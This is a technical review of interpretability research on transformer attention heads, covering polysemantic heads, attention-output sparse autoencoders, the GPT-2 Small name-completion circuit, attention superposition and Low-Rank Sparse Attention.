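Researchers at Anthropic have since compared two heads that show both possibilities in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), presented the tool they used to examine each head's attention patterns and activations over a wide range of text. Both heads came from earlier studies of a single task.

The first is a line-width head. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had studied how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text, and this head helps determine the line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the second token of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

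To check whether the head processes these cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs and used principal component analysis to plot them along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, with few examples outside them. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not tried the more direct test of building three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together these reproduce the original.

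Researchers can identify a head's role without knowing its exact limits. From the examples, one head appeared to join the tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the latents involved had suggested this limit.

Luger and colleagues also explain how a head can have several roles without superposition. A neuron writes in a single direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write in many directions, so it can use different ones for years and for line breaks, and later layers can distinguish the two from its output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head is in superposition.

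The second head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore analysed it with the latents of a large dictionary similar to an SAE. The head selected the right answer to a question in one example and a text's sentiment label in another. In a third, it helped with a dialogue between two speakers. The latents involved were different each time, which would normally suggest that the head has several roles.

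However, in all the examples the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, at a point where the model was about to produce matching content, and then copied it. The researchers also took the latent for "correct answer" and looked for other latents that the head's key weights treat similarly. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content. Their directions were almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them to similar directions. When the researchers repeated this with the latent for years in the line-width head, the closest latents were all about years. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one role, but they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the role precisely enough to test it on every text.

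This head shows why a survey based on SAE latents can overcount roles. Each latent of an attention-output SAE has a single decoder direction, so the SAE needs many latents to represent one operation that copies many different things. Krzyzanowski could recognise ten induction latents as one role because induction is familiar. But if GPT-2 Small has a head like the answer-selection head, its top latents might concern answer letters, sentiment and speakers' names, and the survey would probably have counted it among the 118 polysemantic heads.

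Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced dashboards for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so anyone can now look for such cases in other models. But the head may not be the right unit to survey. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights of attention layers into interpretable parts and finds that these usually span several heads.

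## Interventions that tested what the latents suggested

The survey of GPT-2 Small's heads relied on dashboards, so it would not have exposed a wrong reading of the latents. Kissane and colleagues tested a few of these readings by experimenting on the model without the SAE. If a head has the role its latents suggest, removing the head or changing the part of the text that role depends on should have a predictable effect.

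### Two roles for head 10.2

Some of the top latents of head 10.2 copy digits, and others complete web addresses. The digit latents raise the score of a digit that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The address latents raise the scores of short strings of letters and digits that could follow text such as "pic.twitter.com/".

The researchers wrote artificial prompts for each task. The digit prompts repeated a noun and its digit after some filler text, and the address prompts contained a shortened Twitter link with a random ending. They then zeroed the output of each head in layer 10 in turn and measured how much the loss rose. Zeroing head 10.2 caused the largest rise on both tasks.

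For some other heads, they had looked for a suspected role in ordinary web text, and the results were messier. Their first guesses were often too broad. For example, a search for "succession" finds many cases where a head that continues only series of whole numbers does nothing.

The experiment is good evidence that head 10.2 takes part in both tasks, but weaker evidence that the tasks are unrelated. Head 10.7 also seemed to do several things until copy suppression explained them together. A single explanation looks less likely here, because the model can copy a digit from earlier text but can't copy the random ending of a new link. The ablation doesn't show what share of the head's work these two tasks make up. The researchers also report this test for only one of the 130 supposedly polysemantic heads.

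### Two induction heads in one layer

Olsson and colleagues noticed that language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Comparing the text before each activation with the text before its main source token suggested a difference between the two heads' latents. Each head has a latent that predicts a hyphen by induction. In the strongest example for head 5.1's latent, the four tokens before the predicted hyphen matched the four before an earlier hyphen. In most examples for head 5.5's latent, only one token matched.

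This suggested that head 5.5 performs ordinary induction, predicting B after "A B … A", and that head 5.1 predicts C only after a longer match, such as "A B C … A B". Kissane and colleagues call these short-prefix and long-prefix induction.

They tested the idea with the induction score, the average attention a head gives to the token that induction predicts. On sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help, head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with a short match. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 with one matching token and more than 0.7 with longer matches.

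Random tokens are unusual input, so the researchers also tested real examples of long-prefix induction from the training text. In "A B C … A B", they replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, which means it almost stopped attending to C. Head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

A head can attend to a token without doing much to predict it, so the researchers measured how much each head directly raised the score of the correct next token. Head 5.1's contribution rose steeply once the match was longer than one token, while head 5.5's stayed roughly level.

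A head could also pass all these tests but mostly do something else. To check, the researchers randomly sampled training text and kept the cases where a head gave at least 0.3 of its attention to one token other than the start marker. In these cases, head 5.1 mostly performed long-prefix induction and head 5.5 mostly performed short-prefix induction.

The evidence for this difference is much stronger than for most of the roles in the survey because several kinds of test support it. The difference explains only part of the redundancy, since GPT-2 Small also has induction heads in layers 6 and 7. Heads in other models may also specialise differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found long-prefix induction in both of the heads they studied in a two-layer model, whereas in GPT-2 Small only one of the pair specialises in it.

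The induction score also covers only literal repeats. The HeadVis article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches features instead of identical tokens. The two heads in layer 5 might also differ in fuzzy induction, but these tests would not show it.

### The name-completion task

Wang and colleagues had already given a detailed account, based on heads, of how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so this task could test whether latents added anything to that account. The prompts put the names in either order, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", but "John" is always the repeated name and "Mary" the correct answer.

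Researchers usually measure success on this task by the logit difference, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports an average of about 3.3 on its prompts. A difference of 3.3 means the correct name is about 27 times as likely as the repeated name.

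GPT-2 Small scored the correct name higher than the repeated one in about 99% of these prompts, but its accuracy was only about 91%, because another word can score higher than both names. Accuracy also depends on the prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set. The logit difference between the two names is more useful for studying circuits because it shows effects too small to change the model's first choice.

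In the circuit Wang and colleagues found, duplicate-token and induction heads supply two signals at the second "John". A token signal identifies the repeated name, and a positional signal points to its first occurrence. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, copy both signals to the last token, "to". The signals change the queries of the name-mover heads there, so those heads attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary".

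Wang and colleagues did not work out what the positional signal consists of. It could, for instance, be the position of the first "John" in the text or its distance from the second.

### The role of "and"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5. They split the layer's output at the second "John" into latents and an error term, then zeroed one latent at a time. Hundreds of latents were active there in at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. A drop of 0.2 reduces the ratio of the two names' probabilities by 18%. Zeroing the error term had little effect by comparison, so the SAE had captured most of the signal.

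The dashboards showed that all three latents were active on repeated tokens and depended somewhat on an earlier "and". Two of the latents mattered most for "John and Mary" prompts and seemed to indicate that the earlier copy of the token came just before "and". The third mattered most for "Mary and John" prompts and seemed to indicate that the earlier copy came just after "and".

The same three latents stood out when the researchers changed only each latent's contribution to the S-inhibition heads' value vectors. They also found similar latents in layers 3 and 6, even though they had searched those layers for the latents with the largest effects rather than for anything related to "and".

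An induction head could plausibly supply the position of the name relative to "and". All three latents come mainly from head 5.5. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". In "John and Mary", that token is "and", so the head can copy it, much as the head behind the "board" latent copies "board". In "Mary and John went", it is "went", so information about "and" would have to reach the position of "went" through an earlier layer. The head's attention looks like ordinary induction in both cases, which may be why earlier work on heads missed the difference.

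Head 5.1 is not among the circuit's induction heads. This fits with the head requiring a longer match, since "John" is the only token that matches in these prompts.

The researchers then tested the idea without the SAE. They ran the model on a changed prompt, recorded the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. The share of the logit difference that survives is

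share kept = (difference with inserted outputs − difference with zeros) / (original difference − difference with zeros)

For example, if the original difference is 3 and zeroing these outputs reduces it to 1, a difference of 2 after the insertion counts as 50%.

The first test replaced every name with a random one and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name. These changes removed the token signal from the inserted outputs and altered the absolute positions of the names and the distance between them. The test deliberately preserved only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.

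In the second test, they left everything else alone and replaced "and" with "alongside". If the signal only recorded which name came first, this should have made little difference, but the model kept just over 43%. Other substitutes gave similar results:

| Replacement for "and" | Share kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| a comma | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
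| including | 28.9% |

Together, the tests show that most of what these two layers contribute here doesn't depend on the particular names or on exact positions, and that much of it depends on "and". They don't establish the stronger hypothesis that "and" alone determines the positional signal, because the model kept a considerable share of the contribution with every substitute for "and", and more than two thirds with "plus", which has a similar meaning. The signal might respond to connecting words in general, and most strongly to "and".

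Some of the remaining share may be unrelated to position. Setting the outputs to zero removes everything the two layers usually write, including output that is the same for all such prompts. Inserting outputs from almost any similar prompt would restore that shared output. A useful control would be to insert outputs from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. If the signal works as proposed, this should steer the name movers towards the wrong name and do more harm than replacing "and".

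*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* gives the finding some independent support. It also found latents related to "and" in this task, using SAEs trained after the output projection, so such latents are not peculiar to concatenated z. The interventions by Kissane and colleagues also rule out the explanation that the latents simply record which name came first.

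They also traced how the layer 5 latents contributed to the attention scores of a name-mover head, where a few pairs of latents accounted for most of the variation.

### Layers where the reconstruction fails

The researchers had hoped to describe the whole circuit, from the first layer to the prediction, in terms of latents. To see whether the dictionaries were good enough for this, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction and ran the model on the name-completion task. They measured the logit difference and the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

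| Layers replaced (one at a time) | Effect on the task |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | logit difference stays close to the original |
| 0, 7 and 8 | logit difference falls noticeably |
| 9–11 | logit difference tends to rise, with a relatively high KL divergence |

The high KL divergence in the late layers shows that the reconstructions changed the model's predictions considerably, so the higher logit difference there should not be read as an improvement. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these SAEs lack latents for the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, though they did not check. A reconstruction that omits the copy suppression described by McDougall and colleagues would no longer lower the correct name's logit, so it would raise the logit difference while departing from the model's behavior.

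Next, the researchers replaced several layers with their reconstructions in the same run, grouping the layers by the heads they contain. The reconstructions worked for layers 2 and 4, which contain the previous-token heads, and for layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads. They failed for the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and for the name movers and negative name movers in layers 9 to 11. They also produced a large error for the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3. Replacing layer 3 alone works well, so the problem is probably layer 0.

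The dictionaries therefore describe only the early part of the circuit. They can describe what the induction heads write at the second "John", but not the outputs of the S-inhibition heads that carry this information to the last token or the name movers that use it.

Scores on general text did not predict some of these failures. The SAE for layer 0 fails on this task, even though it recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text and the raters could interpret nearly all the latents they sampled from it. The SAE for layer 1 works well despite recovering only 78%. Anyone studying a circuit with an SAE should therefore first run this check on the task itself.

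One possible reason for the late failures is that the late layers have to represent which name comes next, which may take a separate latent for each name. A general latent such as "this token is a duplicate" serves every prompt, but any one name is rare in the training text, so the SAE has few examples to learn from. Larger dictionaries might help, but this explanation would not account for the failure in layer 0.

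### Dictionaries built from labels

When an SAE does badly on a task, it's hard to know whether the SAE is at fault or whether no small set of directions could do better. Makelov and colleagues addressed this by building a dictionary for the name-completion task from labels. They described each prompt by the correct name, the repeated name and the order of the two, and approximated a head's activation as

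a ≈ average + u(correct name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true minus the average over all prompts. Such vectors were computed from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and z of the 26 heads in the circuit. These dictionaries apply to individual heads, so the comparison concerns SAEs in general and doesn't directly test the ones trained on concatenated z.

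The first tests resemble the check by Kissane and colleagues. One replaces the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Another keeps only the average activation and the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary has captured everything the task needs, the model should do no better in this second test than with the average alone.

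Ordinary SAEs did well on both tests when trained on activations from the name-completion task, but not when trained on activations from general web text. The web-text result doesn't necessarily contradict the good reconstructions Kissane and colleagues got in layers 5 and 6 with SAEs trained on web text, because Makelov and colleagues tested the induction heads together with the duplicate-token heads, some of which are in layer 0, where the layer-wide SAE also failed. The two groups also used different SAEs, so their experiments can't show how much the choice between one head and a whole layer matters.

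A more demanding test edits a single attribute. With the labelled dictionary, one can change the correct name from "Mary" to "Mike" by subtracting the "Mary" vector and adding the "Mike" vector. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does with the real activations inserted from a prompt about Mike. For an SAE, the researchers removed one latent and added another, or made a similarly small exchange.

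An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of two names and their order. It could then pass this test trivially, because exchanging a single latent would replace all the information at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Ordinary SAEs were clearly worse than the labelled dictionary at these edits, even when trained on the task. Gated SAEs, and especially SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, came close to the dictionary. However, the conditions were favourable, because the SAEs were trained only on this task and the best kind kept exactly three latents active, the same as the number of attributes.

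The newer SAEs came closest when a search could choose any active latents that made the edit work. They did less well when the researchers chose the latents whose activity best matched the attribute to be changed. A set of latents can therefore be useful for controlling a model even if those with the clearest labels are not the best to edit.

The labelled dictionaries don't provide a separate test of the role of "and". In all the prompts Makelov and colleagues used, "and" comes between the two names, so the name that comes first is always the one before "and".

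Their experiments do show that an SAE can miss information that matters. The queries of name-mover head 10.0 contain information about both names, and removing either name's information changes the logit difference by about 0.5. In the best SAE they trained there, 85% of the correct names had a reasonably well-matched latent, but no SAE had one for more than about 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the correct names are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated names. Ablating latents one at a time, as in layer 5, can't find a signal that the dictionary has left out, although a large effect from the error term may be a sign that something is missing.

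The same SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names, often splitting this two-valued attribute into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear shared meaning. In layer 5, by contrast, Kissane and colleagues needed only three latents to account for the main effects in both orders.

Two other tasks also suggest that the training data matters. In one, the model should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. With SAEs trained on this task, exchanging as few as two latents per edit gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. For the other task, about animals and sports in children's stories, Makelov and colleagues used SAEs trained on the small model's general training text. Exchanging up to eight of these SAEs' latents did not reproduce the full effect of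 the labelled dictionary.

### A circuit in a larger model

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used SAEs to study how the 18-layer Gemma-1 2B infers a task from examples in the prompt, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The tasks included translation, verb tenses and capitals of countries.

The study used SAEs trained on the residual stream and on the output of each attention layer, along with transcoders for the MLPs. It shows that attention SAEs can contribute to circuits in a larger model. However, these SAEs read what each attention layer adds to the residual stream, after the output projection, so their latents have no decoder slices that would link them to heads.

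The circuit has two main kinds of latent. Task-detection latents are active where an example has just been completed, such as on "cold", and 97% of their total activation is on output tokens like this one. Task-execution latents are active just before the model must give an answer, and 90% of their activation is on the arrows. Adding a task-execution latent to a prompt with no examples made the model better at that latent's task.

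To test the link between task-detection and task-execution latents, the researchers removed the task-detection directions while holding the attention weights fixed. This substantially reduced the activation of the matching task-execution latents in all but two of the 23 tasks. Because the weights were fixed, the drop reflects the information that attention layers carry from the examples to the arrow, and what the MLPs then do with it, rather than a change in where the heads attend.

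Kharlapenko and colleagues also measured how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves when they zero the latents outside it. They scored the full model as 1 and a model with none of the candidate latents as 0. A node is a latent on one type of token, such as the arrows, and circuits with 500 nodes scored 0.6 on average. When they removed latents only in layers 11 and 12, circuits needed about 10 to 60 nodes to reach the same score.

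This circuit isn't complete from end to end either, because the search covered only layers 10 to 17. The researchers left out the earlier layers partly because those layers mostly process individual tokens, and partly because their method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a latent. These estimates agreed poorly with real ablations before layer 6, and for the attention SAEs and transcoders the agreement became adequate only in the last third of the model. The researchers list the quality of their SAEs, the difficulty of the tasks, and the way they combined tokens of the same type as possible causes.

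## Latents produced by several heads together

Some latents come almost entirely from one head, such as the "board" latent, where head 1.6 accounts for nearly all the variance. But three heads each contribute substantially to the "Which" latent, so naming only the largest contributor would be misleading.

Average shares don't show whether a latent needs several heads at once or is activated by different heads on different tokens. Suppose a latent becomes active when the heads' contributions add up to more than 3. In one case, heads A and B each contribute 2 whenever the latent is active, so it needs both. In the other, A alone contributes 4 on half of the tokens where the latent is active, and B alone contributes 4 on the other half. Each head accounts for half of the variance in both cases, but in the second, each activation comes from a single head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues note in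 *Progress on Attention* that latents of attention-output SAEs have no fixed assignment to heads, because the heads' contributions vary from prompt to prompt.

A stricter test is to check each token separately. A latent belongs to a head if, on nearly every token where the latent is active, that head's contribution alone would keep it active and removing that contribution would turn it off. DFA already gives each head's contribution, so the test requires only addition.

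### The attention superposition hypothesis

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the hypothesis that a layer performs more attention operations than it has heads by sharing those operations among the heads.

The researchers tested this with skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. They used conflicting skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head can't learn without errors. They trained one-layer models on random tokens in which certain conflicting skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, the models used at least two heads for each one.

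However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) showed that two heads can solve a large number of these skip-trigrams exactly. For the example above, the solution works like this:

- The first head attends from the current token to itself. At "in" it raises "mind" and at "at" it raises "bay", whether or not "keep" came earlier.
- The second head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of the first head's output.

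The first head might add 5 to the score of "mind", and the second might subtract 5 when "keep" is absent, which makes the total zero. When "keep" is present, the 5 remains. Trained models don't separate the two jobs so neatly, but the researchers were no longer sure that their example was superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* warns that a computation that doesn't line up with individual heads may be an exact algorithm that nobody has understood yet, rather than an approximate one that squeezes in too many operations.

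The two-head solution still shows why studying one head at a time can mislead. Anyone looking only at the first head would conclude that it predicts "mind" after every "in", which the model as a whole doesn't do.

### Five operations in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a model built so that the right answer was known in advance. The researchers created five attention operations, each with its own fixed random OV weights. For every training example, they generated a random residual stream and a random attention pattern for each operation. The target was the combined output of all five operations, passed through a ReLU.

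The model had only two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned two numbers for each operation, which set how much of that operation went into each head. It used the same numbers to mix the five sets of OV weights.

A short calculation shows what this mixing does. Call the two numbers for operation i the vector mᵢ. Multiplying out the mixtures and adding the two heads gives one term for every pair of operations i and j:

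(mᵢ · mⱼ) × (what operation j copies from where operation i attends)

The terms with i = j are the five operations. The other terms are interference, where one operation's attention pattern moves another operation's information. Interference would vanish only if all five vectors were at right angles to each other, but a plane can contain at most two such directions. For example, if the five vectors were evenly spaced around a unit circle, their dot products would be 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs.

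In the trained model, the five vectors formed a pattern much like those in the earlier toy models of feature superposition. The researchers found that the OV weights had to be sparse, or mostly zero; with dense weights, they tended to see no superposition. This may be because, in the formula, each interference term affects only a few output dimensions when the weights are sparse, but all of them when the weights are dense.

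This experiment shows that two heads can carry five operations and that training can produce this arrangement. A model like this is also a good test for any method meant to separate operations, because researchers can compare the method's results with the five true operations.

This experiment can't establish that language models do the same. The researchers supplied the attention patterns, so the model never had to compute them from queries and keys. The model could also mix in negative amounts of a pattern, while a real head's attention weights are always positive. Most importantly, the researchers set the number of operations to five, and nobody knows the number in a real layer.

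Luger and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They suspect that some attention operations involve several heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also doubted that the toy models capture anything that happens in a real one. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret from any single head but clear from a few heads together. The heads that place line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own.

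### Indirect evidence from an 18-layer model

Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer transformer using multi-token transcoders. These detect features at source tokens, move them to later tokens, and write the layer's output there. Each feature moves along its own learned combination of the layer's attention patterns. The researchers compared this design with one in which each feature could use only one head's pattern. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

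The researchers took this as moderate evidence of attention superposition. It shows that combining heads is useful, but there could be other reasons. Two heads might do the same job, in which case a feature tied to one of them would miss half of the output. Combinations can also produce patterns that no single head has. For example, many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

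In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which have the clearest induction heads. One SAE covering both layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error. They conclude that attention representations extend across layers. But if a feature stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, the heads in both layers can read it, and a joint SAE can represent it with one latent instead of two, even if the heads use it for unrelated purposes.

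Wang and colleagues suggest that superposition may also help explain the low rank of attention outputs, since heads that share operations would write to overlapping directions. Heads with separate operations could do this too, for instance if two of them raise the scores of names in different situations, so low rank is weak evidence for or against superposition.

### How Low-Rank Sparse Attention works

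An SAE describes what the heads have already computed. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), developed by He and colleagues, replaces the heads with thousands of much smaller ones, called units here, and trains them to do the layer's job. At each token, a Lorsa layer works as follows:

1. Each unit computes queries and keys from the residual stream and turns them into attention weights, as an ordinary head does.
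2. It computes a single number for each source token, instead of a value vector.
3. It averages these numbers using the attention weights. The result is the unit's activation.
4. The layer keeps the units with the largest activations and sets the others to zero.
5. Each remaining unit multiplies its activation by one fixed output direction, and the layer adds up the results.

Suppose a unit predicts "you" by induction. At the second "thank" in a text, it might give a weight of 0.9 to an earlier "you", whose value is 3, and 0.1 to a token whose value is 0. Its activation would be 2.7, so it would add 2.7 times its output direction, which raises the score of "you".

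Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original attention layer. He and colleagues did this for every layer of two models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Weights per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
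| Weights per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Like an SAE, Lorsa represents the layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But while an SAE on concatenated z receives the heads' outputs at one token and reproduces them, Lorsa receives the residual stream at all tokens so far and must compute what to move and from where. This is harder, and Lorsa generally leaves more of the variance unexplained than an SAE does. Its advantage is that each unit has one attention pattern, whereas an SAE latent may combine the patterns of several heads.

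Lorsa found units that match known kinds of head, including induction, successor, name-mover and copy-suppression heads. Many were narrower than those heads, such as units that perform induction only for last names or only after "and" and "with". A later version of the paper (He et al., ICLR 2026) adds induction units that work on characters within tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues also found units for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three units identify 62 in the same way.

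### How many heads contribute to a unit

He and colleagues wrote each unit's output as a combination of the outputs of the layer's original heads. The coefficients give each head's share and add up to about one. The researchers averaged these shares over more than a million tokens, then found the smallest number of heads whose shares together exceeded 90% for each unit.

If one head supplies 92% of a unit, the count is one. If the two largest shares are 85% and 10%, or 48% and 47%, the count is two. A count of two can therefore describe a unit that draws mainly on one head or one that draws about equally on two. A unit drawing evenly on all 12 heads would have a count of 11.

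The results for Pythia-160M were similar in every layer:

| Original heads needed to exceed 90% | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

By this count, which uses the 90% threshold that He and colleagues define, about half of the units involve several heads. In the main text, they cite the same analysis but put the figure at about 25%. They may have meant only units that need three or more heads, which make up a quarter, but they don't explain the difference.

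Neither figure measures attention superposition directly. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M contribute almost equally to one unit that performs induction for "you". Both are induction heads, so the unit may just merge two heads that do the same thing. It would not meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, because each head makes sense by itself. The near-equal split is still surprising, since head 5.0 contributed more than six times as much as head 5.7 to induction in general. So a head's overall importance for a task is a poor guide to its share of a particular unit.

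Another test by He and colleagues suggests that much of the layer's output can be explained one head at a time. They froze Lorsa's query and key weights at the values of the original heads, which limits each unit to the attention pattern of one original head. The share of variance left unexplained rose only from 11.2% to 12.4%. This is consistent with the larger penalty that Jermyn and colleagues found, because they compared the number of active features needed for the same error, and a small gain in accuracy can take many more features.

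### Comparison with attention SAEs

He and colleagues also compared how well a language model could explain Lorsa units and SAE latents in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were the same size as Lorsa but took the attention output after W_O as input. GPT-4o described each unit or latent from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict activations, or the contributions of source tokens, in both strongly activating and random texts.

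Across 24 comparisons, each with 100 units and 100 latents, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. If the two methods were equally interpretable everywhere, about one comparison would be significant by chance, so some of the nine differences are probably real. Lorsa's overall advantage is slight, and the test can't show whether either method divides the layer into the operations it performs.

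Lorsa has several limits that matter for that question:

- **Shared queries and keys.** In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each set of query and key weights, so they all attend to the same tokens. Such a group is close to an ordinary head with a sparsity rule added. Some groups contain units with no clear connection in meaning, which makes it doubtful that one can understand each unit separately.
- **Wide queries and keys.** Performance fell sharply when these were narrower than in the original heads (64 numbers in Pythia-160M), or when there were fewer sets of them than original heads. Only what a unit copies is low-rank, while where it attends remains as complex as in a full head.
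- **Inactive units.** Most Lorsa units never became active, despite a search for better training settings. The attention SAEs had the same problem.
- **Shared errors.** Lorsa and the SAEs tended to do badly on the same layers and tokens, and their errors pointed in similar directions. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, since both may miss the same things.

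Luger and colleagues point out that Lorsa and multi-token transcoders, like SAEs, split an operation such as copying into many pieces. A layer with thousands of units therefore doesn't necessarily perform thousands of operations.

### Later versions

Wang and colleagues started each group of Lorsa units from one original head, copying the head's query and key weights and choosing starting directions that its inputs and outputs use. This kept many more units active and improved the reconstruction. The 90% count is worth repeating on these units, because starting each group from one head may lead its units to draw on fewer heads.

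The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders for the MLPs in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace a prediction through both Lorsa and transcoder units. It also lists the features that contribute most to each Lorsa unit's queries and keys.

Jermyn and colleagues had less success with a similar replacement layer. They penalised complexity in both the QK and OV circuits instead of limiting each head to one output direction. Some heads performed induction or a particular skip-trigram, but the results were messy and the layer was hard to train. The researchers then turned to simpler experiments, including the multi-token transcoders.

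### Which latents to credit to one head

It is safe to credit a latent to one head when that head passes the token-by-token test or accounts for nearly all of the variance in DFA, as head 1.6 does for the "board" latent. A share of 50% or 60% is ambiguous, because the other heads might be necessary or might just activate the latent on other texts. The head attribution score is less reliable than either check because it depends on the arbitrary scale of each head's z.

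Kissane and colleagues note that ranking latents by their score for a head, as in the survey of GPT-2 Small, selects latents to which other heads contribute little. A latent's scores add up to one, so a latent divided equally between two heads can score at most 0.5 for each. In the two-layer model, 586 latents scored at least 0.6 for head 1.6, so a list of the top ten latents for that head would not include any evenly shared ones.

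Researchers could instead look for shared latents by grouping latents by their scores across all heads. Jermyn and colleagues similarly grouped the features in their multi-token transcoders that used the same combination of heads. One group performed induction in computer code, another seemed to predict delimiters, and a third tracked the position of a token within its sentence or clause.

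## What the dictionaries leave out about where heads attend

An SAE on concatenated z takes in the heads' outputs, but not the queries and keys that determined the attention weights. A latent can therefore show what a head moved and from which token, but not why the head attended to that token. Kissane and colleagues cite QK circuits as an example of what their work does not explain.

Suppose a head has scores of 4 and 2 for two source tokens, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first token's value vector contributes 2 to a latent per unit of attention and the second token's contributes nothing, the latent's activation is 1.76. If changing an earlier word lowers the first score to 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the activation drops to 0.54, although neither value vector has changed. DFA attributes the whole activation to the first token in both texts and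 none of it to the earlier word, even though changing that word caused the drop.

For example, when the "board" latent is strongly active, its DFA comes almost entirely from earlier "board" tokens, but the head attends to them because of the word before each one, which contributes very little to the DFA. Readers can often guess such a rule from the activating texts on a dashboard, but they need an experiment, such as editing the text, to check it.

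### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues found an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose unusual behaviour lies entirely in the QK circuit. In one rhyming text, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred earlier in the text.

They broke down both of the head's circuits using a dictionary of 10 million latents. In the QK circuit, the strongest interaction was between a query latent for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key latent for a line break after an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, the strongest term linked a latent for a line break at the current token to one that predicts a line break. A literal induction head copying a line break would have the same OV term. Other heads match words across languages, pair opposites, pair "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first items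 of two lists.

An SAE on this layer's concatenated z would probably learn a latent for copying line breaks, and DFA would trace it to the line break after "dream". The SAE might well learn the same latent from a head that copies line breaks after repeated words. Nobody has tested this, and the value vector at the line break could contain some information about the rhyme, since the head computes it from the whole residual stream there. Still, neither the latent's decoder vector nor its DFA would show the main difference between the two heads.

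### Splitting a name mover's attention score

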